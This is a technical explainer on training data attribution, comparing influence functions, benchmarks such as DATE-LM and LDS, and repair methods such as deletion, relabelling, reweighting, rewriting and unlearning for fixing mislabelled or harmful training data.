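For data repair, a high score is a good reason to inspect an example. It indicates that the finished model's prediction depends on that example if the rest of what the model has learned stays roughly fixed. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough to find influential or mislabelled examples. But a high score is not enough to predict that a model trained without the example would stop making the error. It also doesn't reliably predict what happens if a developer deletes the example and continues training the existing model, a procedure for which the rank correlations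 ranged from −0.51 to 0.58.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends separating the quantity of interest from the method used to approximate it. A method's scores can fail to match retraining because the method calculates the right quantity inaccurately, which a better approximation could fix, or because it accurately calculates a different quantity, which a better approximation would not fix.

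### Retraining gives a different answer each time

Leave-one-out retraining is also an imperfect standard. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Deleting an example changes this distribution, but one retrained model is only a single draw from the new one.

An average over many runs is more reliable but can still miss some effects. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that deleting one example shifted the average prediction the most, while deleting another barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. The second example would look unimportant in a ranking by average effect.

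Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a justification for influence functions that does not require the loss to have a single minimum. They proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough. Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through every step of a training run, which tends to be more accurate than influence functions but takes much more computation. The proof may help explain why the scores are often useful in networks that violate the original assumptions.

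Randomness affects the scores too. *f-INE* reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all give noticeably different scores when the training data is shuffled differently. In one case, an example scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later. Anyone planning to delete examples could reduce the effect of this randomness by scoring them with several models and deleting only those that rank high in most of them.

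### How researchers check a set of scores

Bae and colleagues used the most direct check, comparing the predicted and actual effects of deleting individual examples. In a large dataset, though, the effect of one example is usually too small to distinguish from the randomness of training. Researchers therefore often use the linear datamodel score (LDS), which tests predictions about many examples at once.

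1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, such as random halves.
2. Train at least one model on each subset and record its output on a target.
3. Predict that output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, then average it over many targets.

The previous section's correlation of 0.39 for EK-FAC on a small GPT-2 model comes from this kind of test. Training several models on each subset and averaging their outputs reduces the noise but adds to an already large number of runs. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the LDS takes hundreds of retrained models, which makes it impractical for larger language models.

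A high LDS doesn't guarantee a successful repair. LDS depends only on the order of the changes, so a method that underestimated every change by a factor of ten would get the same LDS as one that predicted the sizes correctly. LDS is also measured on random subsets, which mix high-scoring and low-scoring examples, while a repair deletes examples from one extreme of the ranking.

A newer method, presented in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling parameters near the trained model and measuring how the losses vary. Kreer, Wu and colleagues report that it predicts the results of retraining with state-of-the-art accuracy. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested influence functions on several language-model tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute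 this partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. Bae and colleagues had found those errors to be small, but in much smaller networks.

### Deleting many examples at once

An influence function predicts a group's effect by adding up its members' scores, but the group's real effect may not equal the sum of its members' real effects. In the four-number example, deleting the 1 raises the test loss by 2.00, and deleting the 2 raises it by 1.22. Deleting both raises it by 6.88, more than twice the sum of the separate rises, because each number had been limiting the damage from the mistyped 10. The influence function predicts a rise of only 1.88 for deleting both. The wrongly labelled email that appeared twice is an extreme case of the same problem.

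In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. To make the test hard, they grouped examples that were likely to affect the model in similar ways, such as those with similar features or gradients, or with large influence on the same test example. They then deleted each group and retrained.

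For these models, the scores ranked the groups in nearly the right order by how much deleting each one would change, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The predicted sizes of those changes were often badly wrong and usually too small. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples in which this pattern fails, so they could not say exactly why it held on all the real datasets.

They also used group scores to compare sources of data. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, a worker's influence on the model was unrelated to how many examples they wrote. They concluded that dataset builders should focus on getting better examples from workers before asking for more. The most prolific annotator is therefore not necessarily the first one to check when repairing a dataset.

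The effect of retraining is harder to predict for deep networks. When Bae and colleagues deleted larger shares of a small network's training data, the error from the straight-line estimate rose sharply, and the retrained network was more likely to reach a different solution. People repairing language models often delete 10% or more of a fine-tuning dataset, which is a large change by this standard, and deleting that much has sometimes failed to remove broad behaviours.

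### DATE-LM: are the scores useful?

Instead of checking predictions about retraining, one can ask whether the scores help with a practical job. Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM, a benchmark for attribution methods on language models, around three such tasks:

- Choosing training data. A method selects examples for pretraining or fine-tuning, and the researchers test the resulting model on standard benchmarks.
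- Finding unsafe examples. Fewer than 100 unsafe examples are mixed into 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds safe examples that resemble them, such as refusals of toxic requests.
- Tracing facts. The method has to find the training examples that support a statement by the model. Jiao and colleagues swapped some names, for instance Google for Microsoft, so that matching words would not be enough.

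The attribution methods included EK-FAC; Grad-Sim, which measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction; LESS, a more elaborate gradient comparison; and MATES, which trains a small model to predict influence. For comparison, Jiao and colleagues used simpler methods that don't estimate influence, including BM25, a keyword search formula, and Rep-Sim, which compares the model's activations on two texts. They also tested classifiers for educational quality and for harmful text.

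| Method | Pretraining data: average accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning data: MMLU accuracy (%) | Unsafe examples: standard / harder version | Facts: recall in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.8 | 60.2 | – | – |
| BM25 | 50.3 | 59.5 | – | 0.24 |
| Rep-Sim | 50.2 | 61.2 | 0.76 / 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Educational-quality classifier | 50.6 | – | – | – |
| WildGuard | – | – | 0.83 / 0.82 | – |
| MATES | 50.1 | – | – | – |
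| Grad-Sim | 50.3 | 58.4 | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LESS | – | 60.0 | 0.70 / 0.48 | 0.57 |
| EK-FAC | – | – | 0.61 / 0.33 | 0.49 |

The pretraining results are for a 1-billion-parameter model at the later of two training stages. The fine-tuning results are for Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the last two columns, the methods that depend on a trained model used Llama 3.2 1B. The unsafe-example score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one.

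No method came first on all the tasks. For pretraining, Grad-Sim did no better than keyword search, although it took 11 times as much computation. For fine-tuning, both gradient methods did slightly worse than random choice on all three benchmarks tested, though on MMLU the random choices themselves differed by up to 1.5 points. The gradient methods did best at tracing facts, where they clearly beat keyword search and slightly beat Rep-Sim.

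In the harder safety test, the data included refusals, and the attribution methods flagged many of them as unsafe because they share a topic and style with the unsafe examples. Deleting those refusals could make the model less safe. WildGuard, a classifier that recognises unsafe text, was almost unaffected. But such a classifier doesn't necessarily identify the examples that influence the model most, as Paulo and colleagues found with bad career advice. Jiao and colleagues also deleted the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the model, which became safer.

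### Do the top-ranked examples contain the right thing?

A good benchmark result doesn't always show that a method found the data responsible for a behaviour. To test this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one GPT-2 model on the full data and another on the filtered data. If only the model trained on the full data had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

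One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, but "I'm playing anymore" is not. At the largest training size, 5.6 billion tokens, the full model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of pairs and the filtered model in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Facts were harder to isolate. A model trained on Wikipedia learned 20.5% of the facts that its data supported, and filtering lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore limited the test to the 261 facts that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not.

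On average, influence functions scored sentences with the target pattern or fact higher than others, but the ten highest-scoring sentences often lacked it. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern, compared with at most 51% for the "anymore" pattern and 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the figure was 26% with the Wikipedia model and 35% with a model trained on other public texts. Keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, since they depend on a handful of words, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns.

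K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Models trained on less text gave clearly better results for reflexives, but the amount of text had little effect on the other patterns.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the texts in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris but not France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues think ranked highly because the scores adjust for gradient size, giving a name more weight in a very short text.

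They did not retrain without the top ten sentences, so the experiment cannot show whether the indirectly related ones contributed. It also used one training run per condition. These results came from subtracting each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. The most practical finding for someone tracing an error is that scoring the right answer alone was not enough for reflexives and the "anymore" pattern. A developer who knows what the model should have said can construct a similar pair of right and wrong answers.

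### Averaging over groups of documents

The scores of individual pretraining documents can be too noisy to interpret. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, when they studied which kinds of text support social reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They sorted the model's pretraining documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled about 10,000 documents from each group. They then used TrackStar to score the sampled documents against four benchmarks and averaged the scores within each group.

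If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the error in their average is about 100 times smaller than the typical error in a single score. Errors that shift a whole group of scores in the same direction do not cancel out, so the averages still needed a separate check.

Customer-support texts about literature had the highest average score of any group for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about people's feelings and intentions, but negative average scores for the three other benchmarks, which test scientific reasoning and factual knowledge. Matlin and colleagues caution that a negative score here means that the documents' gradients oppose those of the benchmark questions, not that the data is harmful.

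HCAI-Lab could not pretrain the model again, so its *Capabilibara* (2026) tested the scores with unlearning, which is further training that pushes a model away from chosen documents. The lab unlearned the 200 highest-scoring documents in each topic and compared the damage with that from unlearning 1,000 random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the high-scoring documents hurt performance on SocialIQA more, by a median of 1.6 percentage points. For the other benchmarks, the difference was between −0.26 and 0.20 points. Matlin and colleagues later repeated the test on two other open models and again found selective damage, although different kinds of text mattered.

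This is some evidence that the scores identify text the model relies on, but it is weaker than evidence from retraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that behaviour suppressed by unlearning can return when a model trains on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. Unlearning also adjusts the finished model by following gradients, so it is closer than training from scratch to what influence scores estimate. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) warns against treating the results as a recipe, for example by adding literature to improve social reasoning. Group averages can help a developer decide which sources to test in a new training mixture, but they can't show which document to correct.

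## What can be done with an example once it is flagged?

Deleting a flagged example is only one possible repair. A developer can also correct the example's label, change how much it counts in training, rewrite its answer, or adjust the finished model to undo its effect. The results can differ even for a single example. In the dataset of 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the 10 should have been a 4 and the test value is 2.5, retraining gives these results:

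| Repair | New fit | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.125 |
| Count the 10 at half weight | 3.14 | 0.207 |
| Delete the 10 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Correct the 10 to 4 | 2.5 | 0 |

Correction works best here, but only because someone knows the right value.

### Removing examples that hurt a subgroup

A developer can delete an example without knowing the right answer, so deletion is practical when there are thousands of suspicious examples and no time to check them. In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) used deletion to improve a classifier's performance on groups where it does badly.

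One task, CelebA-Age, is to tell whether the person in a photograph is young or old. Young women and old men outnumber young men and old women by four to one in the training data, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on the smaller groups. A common remedy is balancing, or deleting examples at random from the larger groups until all the groups are the same size. But it requires a group label for every training example and discards a lot of useful data.

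The alternative, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), requires group labels only for a small validation set. It has five steps.

1. Use TRAK to estimate how much each training example helps or hurts the prediction on each validation example.
2. Average these scores within each validation group. Every training example now has one score per group.
3. Combine the group scores into a single score, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss. The weights are proportional to exp(loss), so a group with a loss of 1.0 counts about twice as much as one with a loss of 0.3.
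4. Delete every training example whose combined score is negative.
5. Retrain on what is left.

A second version needs no group labels. It looks for validation examples whose predictions depend on different training data from the rest, and treats them as a group.

Jain and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. They used three datasets besides CelebA-Age. CelebA-Blond tests hair colour classification, and 94% of the people labelled blond are women. Waterbirds tests whether a bird is a land or water bird, and the birds usually appear against a matching background. MultiNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and negative words are a misleading clue.

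| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age (%) | CelebA-Blond (%) | Waterbirds (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| D3M with inferred groups | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Balancing by deletion | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Balancing by reweighting | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
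| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

Group DRO changes the training procedure rather than the data, so that it minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. D3M used less information and did about as well as Group DRO or better on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, MultiNLI, it was 1.7 points behind.

On CelebA-Age, D3M achieved this by removing about 10,000 examples, while balancing would have removed 30,000. D3M still removed about a fifth of the 50,000 training images. Deleting every example with a negative score removed slightly too many, so a developer who can train the model several times might do better by testing different cut-offs on the validation set.

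D3M also helped with a fault the researchers had not chosen in advance. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Jain and colleagues grouped red wolves by coat colour, and the classifier recognised only 22.6% of those in the group where it did worst. D3M raised this to 52.4%, while accuracy over all of ImageNet fell from 63.97% to 63.71%. The wolf figures are rough, since each class has only 50 test images.

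### Correcting the label

Changing an example z to a corrected version z′ amounts to removing z and adding z′. The influence function for the change therefore contains both gradients:

change in test loss when z becomes z′ ≈ −(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)]

At the original fit of 4, the gradient of the 10 is −6 and the gradient of a 4 is zero. The formula therefore moves the fit by −¼ × (0 + 6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining gives exactly the same result, because the dataset still has four examples and the curvature of the loss hasn't changed.

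The estimated change in test loss is less accurate, again because the formula treats the test loss as a straight line. It predicts a fall of 2.25, but the loss actually falls by 1.125, to zero. This error matters when someone uses the formula to choose the new value. The formula predicts a fall of 3.75 for changing the 10 to 0, which looks better than changing it to 4, but retraining would overshoot the target and leave a loss of 0.5.

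Classification has only a few possible labels, so a developer can calculate the formula for each one and choose the label with the most negative result. That label should lower the validation loss most, and it is often but not always the true one. The equivalent repair for preference data is to swap the accepted and rejected answers, which researchers have tried with OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family.

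### Finding the fewest changes that satisfy trusted cases

The formula considers one label at a time. When many labels are wrong in the same way, as with a biased annotator, correcting any one of them barely changes the model, because the rest still train it toward the same error. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) presents DUTI, a method that considers many corrections together. Given a few cases that an expert has verified, DUTI searches for the smallest set of label changes such that a model trained on the changed labels gets those cases right.

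Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so DUTI lets labels change by degrees. A digit labelled 4 can become 70% a 4 and 30% a 9, for example. The method then minimises

loss on trusted cases + loss on training data with the new labels + γ × average amount of label changed

where the model is always the one that training on the new labels would produce. The middle term keeps the new labels consistent with that model. The last term discourages changes, and γ sets its strength. DUTI starts with γ so high that it changes almost nothing, then halves it repeatedly. The labels that flip earliest go to the top of a list for an expert to check, and the search stops once the list is longer than the expert has time for.

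Zhang and colleagues show that an ordinary influence function is a rough first step of DUTI's search. They compared the two methods on 100 points along a wave-shaped curve, after turning one of its peaks upside down, which made 24 values wrong. They supplied three trusted points, all near one side of the peak. The influence function flagged only points near the trusted ones and missed half of the errors, while DUTI flagged errors across the whole peak.

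Another test of DUTI used 400 images of digits. A neural network imitated an annotator with poor eyesight by labeling blurred copies of the images, and it got 133 labels wrong. With 160 trusted images, DUTI restored the correct label for more than half of the 133 within 200 suggestions. These experiments measured how many wrong labels DUTI found and fixed, not how much more accurate a retrained model became.

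Another experiment used loan applications, where the definition of an error is debatable. Earlier work had suggested that lenders unfairly turned down applicants younger than 25. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 620 older applicants and counted a decision as wrong if it disagreed with that classifier, which gave 96 errors among 340 applications. DUTI found these errors better than the other methods did, but anyone who used it this way would be adopting the classifier's standard of fairness.

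DUTI is also slow. Every step of the search requires retraining the model, which limited it to datasets with a few thousand examples.

### Cleaning in rounds

*CHEF* (Wu, Weimer and Davidson, 2021) describes a system designed for larger datasets that returns to scoring one label at a time but updates the scores as it goes. The system is meant for cheap, automatically generated labels, which are often probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an X-ray shows a certain condition. Because these labels are unreliable, each one counts at a reduced weight of 0.8 until someone has cleaned it.

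1. For every uncleaned example and every possible label, estimate how much the validation loss would change if the example had that label and counted at full weight. The formula is the one for changing z to z′, except that it multiplies the old gradient by 0.8.
2. Choose the ten examples with the largest predicted improvement and suggest the label that produces it.
3. Ask annotators to label these examples. The suggestion can count as one vote alongside theirs.
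4. Update the model and go back to the first step, until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

Working in rounds helps because each correction changes the model, and therefore the value of the remaining corrections. To reduce computation, Wu and colleagues skip examples that can't reach the top ten, which made selection up to 55 times faster. They also update the model without retraining it from scratch, which made updates up to 7.5 times faster. Both methods rely on a simple model with a single best fit, such as logistic regression on the outputs of a pretrained network.

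Wu and colleagues cleaned 100 labels in each of six datasets, which had about 12,000 to 78,000 training examples each. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The largest gain was on tweets about airlines, where F1 rose from 0.6485 to 0.6680 when they cleaned all 100 labels at once and to 0.6697 when they cleaned ten at a time. The difference between those two results is smaller than the variation between runs. On the other five datasets, F1 rose by less than 0.006. Such small gains are not surprising, because they cleaned less than 1% of the labels in each dataset.

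These figures come from using the suggested labels without any annotators, which worked best on almost all the datasets. On one set of chest X-rays, only 79 of the 100 suggestions matched the official labels, but they gave a slightly higher F1 than the majority vote of three simulated annotators who were each wrong 5% of the time. Wu and colleagues point out that the official labels came from an automated tool and contain errors. But CHEF also chooses labels for their predicted effect on the validation loss, so a suggestion can improve the score without being correct. That is a good reason to have someone check the suggestions, especially in medicine, before saving them in a patient's record.

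### Changing how much an example counts

Reweighting multiplies an example's loss by a number, α. Setting α to 0 deletes the example, and setting α to 2 is equivalent to including the example twice. A larger α suits examples that are correct but outnumbered. In the four-number dataset, doubling the weight of the 1 moves the fit from 4 to 3.4 and lowers the test loss from 1.125 to 0.405, even though the 10 remains. A developer could also give extra weight to the one child in the hospital data who had not been readmitted, although a model that relies heavily on a single patient is fragile.

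In Jain and colleagues' results, reweighting whole groups matched D3M's worst-group accuracy of 75.6% on CelebA-Age without discarding any images, though it needed group labels for all of them. On MultiNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Reweighting individual examples has been less successful in language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make four models more willing to decline questions that nobody can answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data by its influence on this behaviour, then took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. In one supposedly helpful example, the assistant declined to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In a supposedly harmful one, it confidently compared two pieces of music after the user had asked whether they were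 "something you know".

Neither doubling the weight of the helpful examples nor deleting the harmful ones reliably made the models decline more often, though both should have. The effects were small, unstable, and sometimes in the wrong direction, and the modified models did no better than the unmodified baseline. Other values of α didn't help.

Luo and colleagues argue that results like these could mean either that the scores identified the wrong examples or that the examples were right but reweighting is too weak a way to use them. Reweighting changes how much an answer counts in training but not its content. The formula for changing z to z′ suggests why changing the content could matter. Deletion can only remove an example's existing gradient, which is small if the model already fits the answer well, whereas a new answer with low probability under the model adds a large gradient.

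### Rewriting the answer

To tell the two possibilities apart, Luo and colleagues used the same examples but changed only the answers, replacing each with a statement that the model could not answer the question. They retrained every model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined.

| Model | Original data (%) | Random examples rewritten (%) | Most helpful examples rewritten (%) | Most harmful examples rewritten (%) |
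|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking raised recall more than rewriting the same number of random examples. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though reweighting those examples achieved little. Rewriting the answers the opposite way, to encourage the model to answer, lowered recall.

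The benefit from the supposedly helpful examples suggests that the scores picked out questions relevant to the behaviour more than they picked out harmful answers. In the smallest model, ranking by the size of the score, regardless of sign, also worked well. Both rankings had larger lasting effects than TRAK, simpler gradient methods and a probe for unanswerable questions. The probe probably did worse because the response in many of its top-ranked examples was already a refusal, which left little to rewrite.

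After rewriting, the models also declined more questions that they should have answered. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 declined, it was right to do so 77% of the time before rewriting and 68% afterwards. Its overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Some of these mistaken refusals are to be expected, since the new answers came from templates that did not depend on the question. Writing a suitable answer to each question might reduce them, but would take more work.

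The side effect was worse when Luo and colleagues applied the method to harmful requests. Rewriting the most helpful examples as refusals raised OLMo 2's score on a set of harmful prompts from 0.792 to 0.880. But its score on XSTest, which checks that a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples left both scores almost unchanged. A developer who uses this repair therefore also needs to test for the opposite fault.

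### Erasing an example's effect from the trained model

All of these repairs involve retraining the model on changed data. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, adjust the finished model instead. This saves time and avoids the risk that a retrained model will lose good properties of the old one. They start from test cases that the model gets wrong and proceed in two steps.

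One way to find the responsible examples is to train the model briefly on the correct answers to the failed cases, with a penalty for changing parameters that matter to the rest of the data, and then check which training examples it fits worse. In the four-number dataset, training on the test value of 2.5 with this penalty moves the fit from 4 to 3.7. The loss falls on the 1, 2 and 3 but rises from 18 to 19.8 on the 10, so only the 10 conflicts with the correct answer.

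To erase the examples, they train the model to fit them worse, again with the penalty:

minimise: −(loss on the flagged examples) + (n/2) × curvature × (distance from the original parameters)²

Removing the 10 this way gives a fit of exactly 2, the same as retraining without it. An older method, which takes a single step based on the influence function, gives 2.5. In a neural network, neither method would match retraining exactly, because the curvature changes as the parameters move.

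Tanno and colleagues tested this on digits and on CIFAR-10 after swapping some labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They used half of the failures to find the responsible examples and the other half to test whether the repair worked on new cases. After erasing the top 15% of examples, they compared the result with that of the single-step method. On the digits, their method fixed more failures for the same loss of accuracy elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, its best accuracy was 5 points higher on the failures but slightly lower on the other test images.

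They treated ordinary fine-tuning on the cleaned data as the upper limit on performance, and erasing came close to it only on the digits. Fine-tuning is therefore the safer choice when it is feasible. Erasing also leaves the dataset unchanged, so the fault will return at the next full training run unless someone cleans the data too.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A high score shows that an example conflicts with the target, but the example may still be correct. Zhang and colleagues describe three situations in which DUTI flags labels and every one of them is right:

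- The model is too simple, for instance when it has to separate two classes with a straight line but the true boundary is curved.
- The trusted cases are unlike anything in the training data, so the model is guessing.
- The model is too flexible and has fitted random variation in the labels near the boundary.

Changing labels would be the wrong repair for any of the three causes. If an expert finds nothing wrong with the flagged examples, Zhang and colleagues advise suspecting one of these causes.

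Inspection can also mislead. In another experiment, Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the images in four classes. Most of the noisy images did not receive high scores, and removing all of them fixed few of the failures. Removing the highest-scoring examples fixed more. Many of these were ambiguous pictures, such as misshapen digits and close-ups of vehicles. A reviewer who deleted only the images that looked damaged would have missed these.

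Few researchers have asked reviewers what would help them. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment, none of whom had heard of training data attribution. The researchers then gave 31 model developers a mock debugging tool, which showed a misclassified bird or a wrong credit decision next to the training examples behind it. The developers could choose how many examples to see and whether to rank them by the effect of removing them, relabelling them or giving them more weight.

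Developers chose ten examples, the most the tool allowed, about 64% of the time, and nobody chose one or two. They said a group gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their explanation of it. Some also wanted to see similar errors together, since one mistake may be part of a wider problem.

The developers in the study did not agree on how to rank the examples. About 39% of their choices were for extra weight, 38% for removal and 23% for relabelling, and the differences were not statistically significant. The choice depended on what the developer thought had gone wrong. For example, someone who suspected that the training data lacked variety wanted to collect more of it. One interviewee said that deletion was not an option where data is hard to obtain, as in medicine, and preferred correcting it. The study was small and recorded preferences on an imaginary task, so it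 doesn't show which display leads to better repairs.

Looking at flagged examples in groups can change the choice of repair. When Jain and colleagues sorted the CelebA-Age photographs by other features, the lowest-scoring groups included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows. Many of those images had wrong labels, and some of the "grey" hair was platinum blond. Removing the five lowest-scoring groups raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, less than the 75.6% from removing individual examples. Correcting the wrong labels could instead have kept those images in the dataset.

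## Does attribution find wrong labels better than simpler checks, and does accuracy rise?

Wrong labels are the easiest harmful examples to study, because researchers can plant them and then count how many a method finds. In their spam experiment, Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the 4,147 training labels and trained a logistic regression model on the words in each email. They then simulated a person checking the emails one at a time, either from highest to lowest self-influence, from highest to lowest training loss, or in random order.

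They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips and measured the share of flipped labels found and the accuracy on test emails. Random checking finds wrong labels in proportion to the number of emails checked, so checking a tenth of them finds about 41 of the 415 wrong labels. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first repaired the dataset after relatively few checks and did better than both alternatives.

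The formulas for logistic regression suggest why self-influence can beat loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to an email's label, and x is the list of words in the email, then

loss = −log p

self-influence ≈ (1/n) (1 − p)² xᵀH⁻¹x

Loss and self-influence both rise as the model assigns the label a lower probability. Self-influence also includes xᵀH⁻¹x, which is large for emails whose words are unusual in the dataset. The model can partly fit a wrong label on such an email because few other emails contain the same words with the correct label, and the loss is then too low to suggest an error.

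Suppose one email has p = 0.5 and xᵀH⁻¹x = 8, and another has p = 0.3 and xᵀH⁻¹x = 2. The second has the higher loss (1.20 against 0.69), but the first has about twice the self-influence (0.25 × 8 = 2.0 against 0.49 × 2 = 0.98). A large xᵀH⁻¹x also pushes unusual emails with correct labels up the list.

### Cheaper checks

Ranking by loss takes one pass over the data and no gradients. Ranking by confidence, the probability p that the model gives to the existing label, takes the same amount of computation and puts examples in the same order when the loss is −log p. Both can miss wrong labels that a neural network has memorised. The CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 99.6% accuracy on partly mislabelled training images had a low loss on most of the wrong labels.

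One remedy is to record the loss or confidence throughout training, since networks tend to fit wrong labels later than correct ones. Another is to use predictions from a model that never trained on the example. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) built a method on such held-out predictions and released it as a free software package, cleanlab.

1. Train on part of the data and predict the rest, rotating the parts until every example has held-out probabilities.
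2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example as a member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.
4. Compare these classes with the labels to estimate how many labels are wrong, scaling the counts to match the number of examples with each label.
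5. Flag that many examples, starting with those whose own label falls furthest below the best alternative.

Here is a small case with eight emails.

| Email | Label | Probability of spam | Probability of not spam | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spam | 0.95 | 0.05 | Spam |
| B | Spam | 0.90 | 0.10 | Spam |
| C | Spam | 0.85 | 0.15 | Spam |
| D | Spam | 0.30 | 0.70 | Not spam |
| E | Not spam | 0.20 | 0.80 | Not spam |
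| F | Not spam | 0.30 | 0.70 | Not spam |
| G | Not spam | 0.60 | 0.40 | Neither |
| H | Not spam | 0.90 | 0.10 | Spam |

The spam threshold is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, which is 0.75. The not-spam threshold is the average of 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, which is 0.50. Email D reaches the not-spam threshold and email H reaches the spam threshold, so both conflict with their labels.

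One of the four emails labelled spam therefore looks wrong. The method could count only three of the four emails labelled not spam, and one of those three looks wrong, which scales up to 1.33 out of four. The total estimate is 2.33 wrong labels out of eight, so the method flags two emails, H and then D.

A simpler rule that flags every disagreement between prediction and label would also flag G. Confident learning does not flag it because this model often gives high spam probabilities, so 0.60 is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

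The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a leopard may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but a blurred leopard is no more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than a sharp one. This is a simplification, since people make more mistakes on difficult pictures. According to MIT CSAIL's *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, the method can find every wrong label without flagging any correct ones under realistic conditions, even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat off for every example and class.

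### Random flips

Influence methods look strongest when the errors are random. In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) flipped 20% of the labels in three image datasets. They also changed 20% of the answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on the result. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels or answers in the top 20% of each ranking. All the table's influence methods use self-influence.

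| Ranking | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Loss | 28.7 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 28.4 |
| Influence function | 42.2 | 21.1 | 19.1 | 67.2 |
| EK-FAC | 42.8 | 25.4 | 17.2 | 67.1 |
| TracIn | 79.5 | 76.3 | 46.4 | 78.4 |
| Diff-In | 91.4 | 88.2 | 53.6 | 86.1 |

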